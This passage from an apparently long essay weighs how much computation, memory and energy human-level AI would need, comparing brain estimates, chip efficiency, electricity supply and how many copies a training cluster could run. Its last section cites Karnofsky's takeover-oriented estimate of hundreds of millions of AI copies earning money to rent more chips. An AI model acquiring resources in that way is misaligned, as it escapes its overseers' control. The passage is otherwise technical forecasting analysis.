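The analogy shows why an exact simulation would waste computation. It can't justify the factor of 100, because engineers knew exactly what a calculator and a games console were supposed to do, and nobody knows that about the brain. The first doubt Byrnes lists is that researchers might miss a principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation, and compensate by using far more computation.

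Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has suggested that the brain may be a poor guide to the minimum that intelligence needs. In a 2018 remark quoted by Byrnes, he said that playing chess better than any person takes something much smaller than an insect's brain. Byrnes checked this roughly and found that a superhuman chess network has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano also thought it conceivable that a system about as smart as a crow, but designed for science, could outperform people at science. However, chess is a narrow task with fixed rules, and Christiano acknowledged that science makes better use of human brains than chess does.

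Other forecasters expected AGI to need much more computing power. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast of 108 people on the site Metaculus was that human-level AGI would need 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes suspects they assumed there would be no important new algorithms. He also thinks a huge language model might pass Metaculus's test without being able to invent science as von Neumann did, so his estimate and theirs may be for different systems.

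### How much would it have to remember?

A chip also has to store the system's knowledge. Storing one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses would take 100 terabytes, far more than any single chip can hold. Byrnes originally estimated that an adult brain holds only about 10 gigabytes (GB) of information, or about a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

He reached this estimate by comparing the brain with GPT-3. He guessed that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 GB and contains 100 times as much vocabulary, gossip and other facts as any person knows, so one person's knowledge of this kind would take up about 1 GB. He estimated that at least a tenth of the cortex stores such knowledge, so the whole cortex stores about 10 GB. As a check, he calculated that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate 10 GB.

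In June 2024 Byrnes raised the bound to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of people with exceptional memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly knew at least 9,000 books nearly word for word. Byrnes says the change makes little difference to his beliefs. But an RTX 4090 has only 24 GB of memory, so a system that actually used 100 GB would no longer fit on the card. To run on a single card, it would have to keep most of its knowledge in slower storage until it was needed. Byrnes thinks human memory works somewhat like this, because a person may need a hint before recognising that a painting resembles an old drawing.

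Jacob Cannell, an engineer, thinks the full size of the brain's network matters. In *Brain Efficiency*, he argues that one GPU from 2021 has enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's slow speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. About 1,000 GPUs could hold the network and run 1,000 copies of it at once. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he puts the brain's capacity at perhaps 10 terabytes, which is lower than the figure implied by *Brain Efficiency*.

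| Estimate | Memory | H100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2023 | 10 GB | 1 |
| Byrnes, corrected in 2024 | 100 GB | 2 |
| Cannell, 2023 | 10 terabytes | 125 |
| One byte per synapse | 100 terabytes | 1,250 |

Reading the memory takes more energy than holding it. Byrnes notes that the RTX 4090 can read 1,000 GB a second, enough to go through 10 GB of knowledge a hundred times a second, or 100 GB ten times. At the H100's 0.21 joules per GB, reading at that rate would take 210 watts. Cannell considers a network of 10¹⁵ bits, read a hundred times a second from memory chips 3 centimetres away, and calculates that moving the bits alone would take 300 kilowatts. With the H100's figure, which covers everything the chip does while it reads, the total would be 2.6 megawatts. A brain avoids this traffic because each synapse both stores a connection's strength and uses it there. Only the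 neurons' signals travel, and Cannell estimates that this means moving about 10,000 times fewer numbers.

The gap between 210 watts and 2.6 megawatts comes entirely from how many bytes the chips must read each second. If 1,000 copies shared one set of weights, each would account for only 2.6 kilowatts, but copies that kept learning separately couldn't share weights.

In the comments on Byrnes's essay, Cannell argued that the amount of information in the brain doesn't matter, because a circuit that uses little computation is never compact. For example, a compressed model of a three-dimensional scene may need all its parameters to compute a single point, while a much larger index can look up the point almost at once. He also objected that GPUs reach their advertised speed only on dense blocks of numbers. Most possible connections between neurons don't exist, so imitating the brain with dense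 blocks would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He estimated that the memory traffic alone would require about 100 RTX 4090s per brain, which would draw 45 kilowatts at 450 watts each.

Byrnes replied that if the brain uses so many synapses to save arithmetic, it should need much less arithmetic than GPT-3 for similar work. By his upper bound, a tenth of the cortex thinking for 0.3 seconds would do about 3×10¹² FLOP, compared with 3×10¹¹ for a forward and a backward pass through GPT-3. By the 6*N* rule, the two passes take about 10¹² FLOP, which reduces GPT-3's advantage from tenfold to threefold. Cannell put the brain and GPT-3 within the same range of uncertainty. Neither result suggests that the brain saves much arithmetic. However, GPT-3 could do much less than a person, and another commenter objected that Byrnes had assumed the hardest part of the question, that a 2022 language model already stored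 enough for human-level language.

Developers have since moved in the direction Cannell describes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses only about 3 per cent of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, so it uses more memory in order to do less arithmetic. At one byte per parameter, it needs 16 times the memory of Byrnes's corrected bound of 100 GB. Byrnes could still be right, because such a model also stores far more facts than any person, but nobody has yet shown that a system with 100 GB of memory can do what a person does.

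### Why the Landauer limit settles little

Cannell also claims that chips can't become much more efficient than the brain, because the brain is already close to what physics allows. The argument begins with the Landauer limit, the least energy a device must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information. The limit is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is about 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.018 electronvolts (eV). A device using 20 watts could therefore erase at most about 7×10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith's limit method gets its number from this rate.

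The H100 at peak speed uses about 240 million times this energy for each FLOP, although a FLOP involves erasing many bits. Published figures for nervous systems disagree enormously:

- *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* calculates a limit of 2.37 watts for the human brain and compares it with the 3 watts that the brain uses for computing and communication, so the brain would be only 1.26 times above the limit.
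- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the brain about half a million times above it, in a passage that Cannell quotes.
- *Brain activity and cognition* reports that a blowfly spends about 5×10⁻¹⁴ joules on each bit of visual information, which is 17 million times the limit.

The estimates disagree largely because they count different things. The 1.26 comes from treating every new stretch of a neuron's electrical waveform as the erasure of the previous one, whereas the blowfly measurement counts only information about what the fly sees. Nobody knows how many bits a brain has to erase to have a thought, so the limit can't be used to calculate the least energy a thought could take. In principle, a computer could do long calculations with very few erasures by keeping every step reversible, but nobody has built a practical one.

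Cannell sets the minimum energy higher. He argues that a reliable bit takes about 1 eV, over 50 times the Landauer limit, and that a synapse, which works with graded signals, needs about 100,000 charged particles to multiply with 8-bit precision. He also assigns a minimum energy to every nanometre of wire. On these assumptions, the brain uses within about a factor of ten of the minimum energy for its size.

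*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by DaemonicSigil, disputed each step of Cannell's argument. A device can recover most of the energy that makes a bit reliable. The minimum energy for a digital 8-bit multiplication is below 0.32 eV, against about 6,000 eV by Cannell's method. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, which don't recover this energy, and accepted that he should say so every time.

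Cannell's claim that wires need at least about 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules) held up less well. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes a calculation by a participant called spxtr for 100 metres of ordinary coaxial cable. With 1 watt of signal, the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat and can carry up to 160 billion bits a second, which works out to about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it.

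Cannell is still right that moving a brain's worth of weights back and forth on present hardware would take a great deal of power, because wires on real chips use 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. But that engineering limit can shift, for instance if designers put memory and arithmetic in the same place. The Landauer limit therefore gives no reason to think that machines must stay less efficient than brains, and it can't be used to predict how soon they could catch up.

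### Learning on 3.5 megawatt-hours

A brain also needs little energy to learn. Running at 20 watts, it uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) over 20 years of growing up, including the energy for all its thinking. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* gives over 1,000 MWh for training GPT-3, nearly 300 times as much. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, about 88,000 times the brain's total.

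That gap arises partly because Grok 4's training involved more arithmetic and partly because its hardware used more energy per operation. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain performs about 6×10²³ FLOP in 20 years. Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours, at 30 per cent of peak speed, come to about 2.7×10²⁶ FLOP. On these assumptions, Grok 4's training involved about 420 times more arithmetic than the brain's 20 years, and each operation took about 210 times more energy. If the brain instead performs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the arithmetic differs by a factor of only four and almost the whole gap comes from the hardware, so a better learning method alone could save little energy.

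The difference in data is easier to establish, because it doesn't require a FLOP estimate. A person encounters roughly 300 million tokens of language in 20 years. GPT-3 was trained on about 1,000 times as many, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion, about 150,000 times as many. Children also learn from seeing, touching and moving, so language is only a fraction of their data. But people born blind become generally intelligent, so general intelligence can't require vision.

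In the discussion with Byrnes, Cannell attributed the brain's ability to learn from little data to its size, because a larger network can reach the same performance with less data. A brain needs few resources to add synapses but has little time to learn, so it uses a huge network and few examples. Developers have plenty of text but too little memory, so they train smaller networks on more examples. He estimated that the brain's language areas learn with 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP, compared with 3×10²³ for GPT-3. If he is right, a machine could learn from much less text, but it would need far more memory.

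The researcher Carl Shulman argues that the brain uses little energy to learn because human lives are short, so it stops learning long before it has used its capacity. The usual rule for transformers is about 20 training tokens per parameter, which implies that a network with 100 trillion synapses should learn from 2×10¹⁵ tokens. If one thought every 0.3 seconds counts as a token, this would take about 20 million years, far longer than early humans lived. Byrnes thinks there is probably some truth in this but is somewhat sceptical that it is most of the explanation. He doubts that the brain's memory is so large or that the transformer rule applies to it, and he credits a different learning algorithm. He does accept that spare capacity helps with learning, because a learner has to keep track of many possible explanations until the evidence favours one. A system may therefore need more memory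 to learn something than to store what it finally knows.

### Does evolution count as training?

A newborn's brain already has a structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Some researchers regard this evolution as a training run over millions of lifetimes, which the 3.5 MWh figure leaves out. Even one million lifetimes of 20 years, at 3.5 MWh each, would add up to 3,500 GWh, about 11 times the estimate for Grok 4.

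However, evolution can't have passed on much finished knowledge. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. That is far too little to set the strengths of 100 trillion synapses individually. The genome can pass on a wiring plan, a learning rule and a set of drives, which are more like a language model's source code and training settings than its weights.

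A design short enough to fit in the genome can still be hard to find. Byrnes expects that the fine-tuned details behind human intelligence, such as the settings of the learning rule and the layout of the network, are few enough for a small team of programmers to work out by trial and error. Cannell thinks that evolution searched the possible designs thoroughly and arrived at similar solutions in several distant lineages, and that researchers have by now rediscovered most of them. He therefore doubts that a dramatically better design remains to be found. Byrnes expects one, because he thinks the brain's learning algorithm differs in important ways from today's neural networks. The genome's size doesn't settle this disagreement, because it limits the length of the design but not the number of failed designs that came before it.

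Whether to count the energy used by evolution depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who already knew the brain's learning method would need energy only to train each new system, so the energy evolution used would be irrelevant. If the method still has to be found, the search takes energy too, and it is fair to compare evolution with all the computing developers use for experiments and failed designs. That already takes many times as much computing as their final training runs. Language models also benefit from evolution, because they learn from text written by people with evolved brains.

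## Would advanced AI need more energy than could be supplied?

A sceptic can accept that a brain runs on 20 watts and still doubt that anyone could power a machine that does the same work. The argument has four steps:

1. An advanced AI has to perform *C* operations per second.
2. Chips deliver *e* operations per joule, so the AI draws *C*/*e* watts.
3. Power stations can supply only so many watts, and buyers will pay only so much for them.
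4. *C*/*e* is more than that, so the AI is impossible, or too expensive to be common.

The same steps apply to training, with a total number of operations in place of a rate. The assumption that AGI will resemble a language model usually affects the first step, through the estimate of *C*. It also affects the second, because *e* describes chips that work best on large blocks of multiplications.

The table shows how much depends on *C*. It assumes chips that draw 700 watts and run at 10 per cent of their peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Google's factor of 1.72 for the rest of the data centre, electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and a rent of $3 an hour per chip.

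| FLOP/s needed | Place in Carlsmith's estimates for the brain | Power | Electricity per hour | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Low end of the mechanistic range | 120 watts | 1 cent | $0.30 |
| 10¹⁵ | More likely than not enough | 12 kilowatts | $1.20 | $30 |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of the mechanistic range | 1.2 megawatts | $120 | $3,000 |
| 10²¹ | Under 10 per cent chance of needing more | 12 gigawatts | $1.2 million | $30 million |

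In every row, renting the chips costs 25 times as much as powering them, so chip costs would make AGI too expensive long before electricity costs did. Some forecasters who gave transformative AGI a 0.4 per cent chance by 2043 required it to do most human work for less than $25 an hour. At these prices, $25 would rent eight chips for an hour or power about 200 for the same time.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* lists the belief that AGI would need an impossible amount of electricity among its reasons for estimating *C*. If Byrnes is right that a single gaming card is enough, that belief is wrong. He also rejects the idea that the first AGI would have to use nearly all of the world's largest cluster. Researchers run far more experiments on small clusters, so a start-up or a university group might find a better algorithm first and develop it on the machines it already has.

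### Superintelligence costed from a brain simulation

In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan take *C* from a simulation of brain tissue. They calculate the power of an artificial superintelligence as

*E* = *E*(brain) × *f* × *G* × *s*,

where *E*(brain) is the 12 watts they allow for a brain, *f* is how many times less efficient a computer is, *G* is the number of people the machine has to match, and *s* is how far it has to surpass them.

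Stiefel and Coggan get *f* from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which simulated 10 million neurons of a mouse's cortex in great biological detail. The simulation drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to reproduce one second of brain activity, so it ran about 30,000 times slower than the brain. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating it the same way would draw 2.7 gigawatts. They conclude that the brain is 9×10⁸ times more efficient, then multiply by 30,000 to account for the simulation's slower speed, which gives *f* = 2.7×10¹³. They set *s* to 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Matching one person then takes 9.7×10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States. Matching all 8 billion people takes 7.8×10²⁴ watts, about 2 per cent of the Sun's output.

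One of the divisions is wrong. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25×10⁸, so both results are four times too high. The brain's efficiency also cancels out, because *f* is the simulation's power divided by the brain's, and the formula then multiplies *f* by the brain's power. The formula therefore gives only the power needed to run this particular simulation in real time.

That simulation does far more arithmetic than a brain could. At the stated speed of 1.46×10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it takes eight hours and 4.2×10¹⁹ FLOP to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. A whole human brain would take 4.2×10²³ FLOP for each second. By the Landauer limit, a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7×10²¹ bits a second, so the simulation would perform 60 operations for every bit the brain could erase. Most of these operations are used to reproduce the biology.

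Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but they insist that it must do the same amount of computation and that clever programming cannot reduce it. They allow that leaving out biological detail might reduce the requirement by a factor of 1,000. Dividing their own figure for one person by 1,000 gives 970 gigawatts, or 240 once an error in their division is corrected, which is a fifth of American capacity. That would still be absurd for one machine, but it contradicts their claim that, under any reasonable assumptions, the power needed is orders of magnitude more than a large industrial country has.

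No evidence supports their premise of equal computation. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, argues that the energy needs of a newly designed AI may have little to do with those of a simulated brain. The AI might work directly on high-level representations, such as concepts, without computing billions of neural firings. In a blog post of the same title, he adds that few if any AI developers think they must stay with current architectures. Language models already show that a machine can do some difficult intellectual work without simulating biological neurons.

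The factor *G* is harder to overcome with better design. At Carlsmith's central estimate, with 12 kilowatts per brain, a machine equal to three times all human brains combined would still need about 240 times American generating capacity. But superintelligence doesn't require matching everyone's brains combined, and the comparison with chimpanzees is between individuals. Stiefel and Coggan expect superintelligence to require computers that work more like biology, but they don't claim it is impossible in principle.

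### A million data centres

One forecaster put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000. One reason was that repeating developers' existing scale-up of reinforcement learning would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year. These numbers come from Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, written in November 2025.

Ord began with two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. When the model could write 100 times as much before answering, its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from about 20 to 80 per cent. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement training, the score rose only from about 33 to 66 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, the line for training is half as steep, so matching the gain from 100 times as much writing would take 100² = 10,000 times as much training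 compute.

Two earlier studies, by Jones and by Villalobos and Atkinson, estimated that using 100 times more compute for training, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, has about the same effect as using 1,000 times more compute for inference. Two such steps would therefore match about a million times more inference compute. Grok 4 was trained on 200,000 GPUs, and a millionfold increase would mean replacing each GPU with five data centres of 200,000 GPUs.

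The electricity figure is about right. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 used 310 GWh, and a chart from xAI suggests that reinforcement learning took about half of the compute, or roughly 155 GWh. A million times that is 155,000 terawatt-hours (TWh), while the world generates roughly 30,000 TWh of electricity a year. Changing the assumptions does not easily remove the problem. If a GPT-sized step were worth only 100 times more inference, reinforcement learning would still need 10,000 times the compute, or 1,550 TWh. However, the slope comes almost entirely from one company's models on versions of one mathematics test.

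Ord draws a narrower conclusion than the forecaster. He thinks developers could scale reinforcement learning by another 10 or 100 times and get a further jump or two in reasoning ability. When reinforcement learning already makes up half of the training compute, scaling it tenfold makes the whole run 5.5 times larger, which would take 1.7 TWh on Grok 4's figures. Scaling it a hundredfold would take about 16 TWh. The million data centres would be needed for a full GPT-sized step by reinforcement learning alone. Pre-training would need 100 times the compute for the same step, and even 100 times the energy of Grok 4's whole training run is only 31 TWh.

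Developers also do not have to keep using the current form of reinforcement learning. Ord calculates that, per FLOP, it gives a model less than a ten-thousandth of the information that next-token prediction does, because a long attempt may receive only one score at the end. A commenter on his analysis pointed out that companies have a strong incentive to find a more efficient method before they build a million data centres. One candidate is Sutskever's value function, which scores an attempt before it is finished.

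The remaining option is to let models write more, and energy could then become a real constraint. The example model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2.4 joules per token, counting the whole data centre, so it draws 240 watts at 100 tokens a second. If it wrote 1,000 times as many tokens to do the same work in the same time, it would draw 240 kilowatts, which would cost $24 an hour in electricity and about $600 an hour in rent. A company might pay that for a scientific discovery, but would be unlikely to pay it for answering email.

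Language models kept improving after Ord and the forecaster wrote. In 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent under comparable conditions, and this did not require a million data centres. The rise fits Ord's prediction of a further jump or two, and it shows that the resources needed for one training method are a poor guide to how much progress is possible.

### Have chips stopped improving?

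*Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025) makes an argument that depends less on any particular design. Tim Dettmers is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, known for methods that store a model's weights in fewer bits. He starts from the fact that a computer has to bring data together before it can combine them. A processor's larger caches use the same technology as its smaller ones but are slower because the data has further to travel. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but do much less for the efficiency of moving data, so memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area. Dettmers writes that an engineer could easily build a chip capable of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s but could not supply it with data fast enough to use that capacity.

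He adds that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. Rapidly improving GPUs used to provide them, but he thinks performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on improvements that work only once, such as faster memory and storing numbers in 16, then 8, then 4 bits. He expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027, and thinks scaling can continue for one or two more years.

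Nvidia's published specifications allow a partial check for energy.

| Chip | Introduced | 16-bit FLOP per joule at peak | Joules to read 1 GB from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 4.2×10¹¹ | 0.33 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1.4×10¹² | 0.21 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.3×10¹² | 0.13 |

Arithmetic per joule improved 5.4-fold in seven years without any reduction in precision, while data read from memory per joule improved 2.7-fold. Dettmers is right that memory lags behind, but his claim that GPUs no longer improve meaningfully is too strong, at least for energy. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* cites Epoch AI's estimate that chips of the present kind could still become about 200 times more efficient.

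Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later in an essay, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He points out that leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, use only about 20 per cent of their chips' peak speed, and that models generating text often use less than 10 per cent (Together AI, *Research POV*, 2025). He also notes that developers trained the models of 2025 on older hardware, before clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips were in use.

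Raising chip use from 20 per cent to 100 per cent would give five times the computation, though no real program gets that far. Training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, so perfect software would provide one year's growth. Chip use is low during text generation largely because the chips are waiting for data, as Dettmers argues. In his discussion with Fu on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers again stressed the limits imposed by moving data between memory and processor, while Fu stressed the performance that developers leave unused. Both can be right, because the hardware has a limit and current software is well short of it.

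Developers can also make a model move less data. DeepSeek's 2026 model V4.1-Flash stores 437 times less data per token of context than the company's first model, which reduces the data traffic that Dettmers worries about. Dettmers, who wrote after DeepSeek had made much of this saving, considers the transformer close to physically optimal and expects very small gains from changing attention.

His argument also gives no value for *C*. He explains why computation will stop getting cheaper, but a limit on growth rules out AGI only if AGI needs more computation than the limit allows. In an earlier online debate he estimated that AGI would need around 10²¹ FLOP/s. A critic noted that half of the forecasts on Metaculus fell between 3.9×10¹⁵ and 4.1×10²⁰, and that the brain had to run on 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, so a machine without those constraints might look very different. Dettmers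 himself says small companies such as Moonshot AI reach frontier performance with few resources, and warns that large clusters will become a liability if research brings bigger gains than scale does. If research can do that, AI could keep improving after scaling ends.

His deadline for scaling has not passed. The 2026 results contradict his suggestion that Google's Gemini models might signal a plateau, but they don't show how much of the gain came from larger training runs.

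### How much electricity is there?

The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that the world's data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or about 1.5 per cent of global electricity. Their average demand was 47 gigawatts, and much of the electricity went to ordinary computing such as websites, storage and business software. The agency's main projection for 2030 was about 945 TWh, just under 3 per cent of global electricity. It later reported that use rose sharply in 2025 even as supply bottlenecks worsened.

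Grok 4's final training run, at 310 GWh, amounts to less than a thousandth of the 2024 total. But suppose the compute for the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year from mid-2025, while chips deliver 27 per cent more arithmetic per joule each year, as they did between the V100 and the B200. If each run lasts 130 days, its energy and power would be:

| Year | Energy for the largest run | Average power |
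|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.3 TWh | 0.1 gigawatts |
| 2027 | 4.8 TWh | 1.5 gigawatts |
| 2028 | 19 TWh | 6 gigawatts |
| 2030 | 290 TWh | 94 gigawatts |

The agency projects that all data centres will draw an average of 108 gigawatts in 2030, and one run would draw nearly as much that year. Growth at this rate must therefore slow before then, whatever happens to demand. Dettmers's limit of one or two years would have to come from money or the supply of chips, not electricity, because a run in 2027 would draw 1.5 gigawatts, the output of one or two large power stations.

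Even if training compute grows more slowly, there may still be enough energy for AGI. Nobody knows whether AGI needs a training run as large as those expected in 2030, and better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given ability. A local power shortage can still matter a great deal to a company, because a new data centre may wait years for a grid connection.

### Would a better design need other chips?

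A design that needs less arithmetic saves energy only if chips can run it well. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, described how an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Unsuitable hardware held back neural networks for decades. Researchers knew the main training method by the 1980s, but ordinary processors did its multiplications almost one at a time. Researchers later began using GPUs, which manufacturers had developed for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another group did similar work with a few GPUs.

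The hardware lottery makes the transformer's success weaker evidence that it is better than other designs, since it suits GPUs unusually well. A network in which few neurons are active at a time, in an irregular pattern, might need a hundredth of the arithmetic and still run more slowly on a GPU, because GPUs are fast only on dense blocks of numbers. Researchers would then discard it. They might have overlooked such a design for this reason, though the history doesn't establish that one exists.

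Most of the alternatives that developers have already scaled up, including sparse attention, hybrids, diffusion models and JEPA, run on GPUs and need no new hardware. Meanwhile, chip designers are adapting to language models. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI and other leading developers are evaluating systems from Cerebras and Nvidia's Groq chips, which give up some total output to answer individual users very quickly. Both keep weights in memory on the chip, whereas a server with eight B200s has to read them from separate memory at a maximum of 64 terabytes a second. At that speed, a model with 100 GB of active weights can generate at most 640 tokens a second for one user.

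More radical chips change how the machine calculates. Three approaches get the most attention, and their evidence differs in quality.

**In-memory computing** stores each weight where the chip uses it. In the analogue version, each weight is the conductance of a tiny device. Applying a voltage to the device multiplies that voltage by the weight to produce a current, and the currents from many devices add up where their wires join. The chip can therefore multiply and add without moving the weights. Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM (2023) measured 12.4×10¹² operations per joule on such a chip, about four times the peak efficiency of an H100 using 8-bit numbers. Their speech-recognition model had 45 million weights on five chips. At that density, 100 billion weights would need about 11,000 chips. The researchers trained the network elsewhere and then wrote its weights to the devices, which suits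 a model with fixed weights better than one that keeps learning.

IBM's NorthPole is a digital chip that also keeps all its weights beside the arithmetic units. Appuswamy and colleagues (2024) ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on 16 NorthPole cards, which produced 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts, or 0.024 joules per token. This was about 73 times as energy-efficient as the GPU closest to it in speed per user. The advantage would be smaller against a GPU serving many users at once, since an H100 at peak speed would in theory need only 0.004 joules per token for the arithmetic. Each card holds 224 megabytes, so a 100-gigabyte model would need about 450 cards, which would draw about 19 kilowatts.

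**Neuromorphic chips** imitate the brain's spikes. Each artificial neuron has memory nearby and sends a signal only when something changes, so inactive parts of the network use little power. Intel's Hala Point, a research system from 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws at most 2,600 watts. Scaled up to the 10¹¹ neurons of a human brain, it would draw about 226 kilowatts, or about 1/12,000 of the 2.7 gigawatts that Stiefel and Coggan calculated before they corrected for speed. But its neurons are much simpler than biological ones, and nobody has trained a spiking network with abilities close to those of a leading language model. The energy saving depends on finding a useful network that stays mostly inactive.

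**Thermodynamic computing** uses the random noise in electronic circuits, which ordinary chips use energy to suppress. Some AI models draw random samples, and a GPU has to imitate the randomness with arithmetic. A thermodynamic chip contains circuits that flip between 0 and 1 with an adjustable probability. Engineers connect these circuits so that each influences its neighbours, and the network settles into patterns that follow the distribution the model has learned.

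The start-up Extropic has designed hardware that uses this approach. In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (2025), Jelinčič and colleagues at the company, with a co-author from MIT, estimate that the design could match GPUs on a simple benchmark of tiny clothing pictures with about 10,000 times less energy. They built and measured small random-bit circuits, but they simulated the full system and calculated its energy use from a physical model. The factor of 10,000 is therefore a projection for an easy task. It is weak evidence of the savings for a model with billions of weights, because the hardware would also have to store those weights and move data between chips.

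AI chips account for 0.14 of the 0.24 Wh that Google measured for its median prompt. Chips that used no energy would therefore cut the total by a factor of 2.4, or somewhat more because there would be less heat to remove, but not by a factor of 10,000. Larger savings would require designers to reduce the energy used by the rest of the data centre too.

### Which versions of the argument hold up?

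| Version | If AGI is a language model | If the design changes |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence would take more power than a country has (Stiefel and Coggan) | Fails, because a language model doesn't simulate neurons | Holds only for detailed simulations of brains |
| More reinforcement learning would take a million data centres | Holds for a GPT-sized step by that method alone | Fails if the new method learns more from each attempt |
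| Moving data sets a floor on energy (Dettmers) | Holds for chips with separate memory | Holds for any large network on such chips, but not at the same level if the network or its data traffic shrinks |
| Training compute cannot keep growing fivefold a year | Holds, probably before 2030 | Holds, but may no longer matter |
| AGI would be too expensive to be common | Possible, if it needs about 1,000 times more tokens for each task | Possible, if it needs well over 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on today's chips |

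None of these versions of the objection shows that AGI is impossible. If the design stays the same, the versions that hold up show limits on how fast developers can scale or how cheaply they can use one method. A new design would not necessarily remove the cost objection. At current prices, a brain-like system that needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would cost $3,000 an hour to rent, while a language model that writes 100 tokens a second costs about 60 cents an hour.

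## How many copies of an advanced AI could run at once?

The mass-production argument is that an AI that costs 60 cents an hour to rent matters more if its owner can run a million copies. Bringing up another engineer takes about 20 years, but a developer can start a second copy of a trained network as soon as the file containing its weights has reached another computer. Each extra copy then costs only the chips and electricity it uses, and the developer already owns or rents many chips because it needed them for training.

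In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky estimated how many copies of an advanced AI could run at once. He imagined an AI, arriving around 2036, that could do more or less anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. He assumed it would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run. The compute used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could use the same compute to run several hundred million copies for a year, which he compares to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips.

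Anthropic's Dario Amodei describes many copies of an advanced AI running at once as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that the resources used to train such a model could run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this number of instances matches the size of the clusters projected for about 2027. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed, using 6 per cent of its compute.

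### Counting copies of a language model

The usual rules of 6*ND* FLOP for training and 2*N* FLOP per token for running are enough to derive the count for a language model. A cluster that trains a model with *N* active parameters on *D* tokens in *T* seconds performs 6*ND*/*T* FLOP/s. A copy that handles *r* tokens a second needs 2*Nr* FLOP/s. Dividing the first by the second gives

copies = 3*D*/(*T* × *r*).

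The number of copies a training cluster can run does not depend on the model's size, because a larger model needs more arithmetic for each token but also needs a proportionally larger cluster to finish training in the same time. With 3×10¹³ training tokens, 100 days of training (8.64×10⁶ seconds) and each copy generating 10 tokens a second, the cluster can run about 1.04 million copies. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the cluster would consist of about 7,000 H100s running at 30 per cent of peak speed, and each chip would serve about 150 copies.

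Ten tokens a second is close to the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts at 380 words a minute, or about 8.4 tokens a second. The result also agrees with an older estimate, quoted in *Counting AGIs*, of about 300,000 copies of GPT-4, each writing 10 words a second. The formula gives about 300,000 copies for a model trained on about 12 trillion tokens in 100 days.

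A cluster can run fewer copies if each one runs faster. The cluster that runs a million copies at 10 tokens a second can run only 100,000 at 100 tokens a second. To run a million copies at ten times human speed, the low end of Amodei's forecast, a developer would need a cluster large enough to train a model on the equivalent of 290 trillion tokens in 100 days. That is over six times as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash. Reinforcement learning could account for part of that training, because it adds compute without needing more text.

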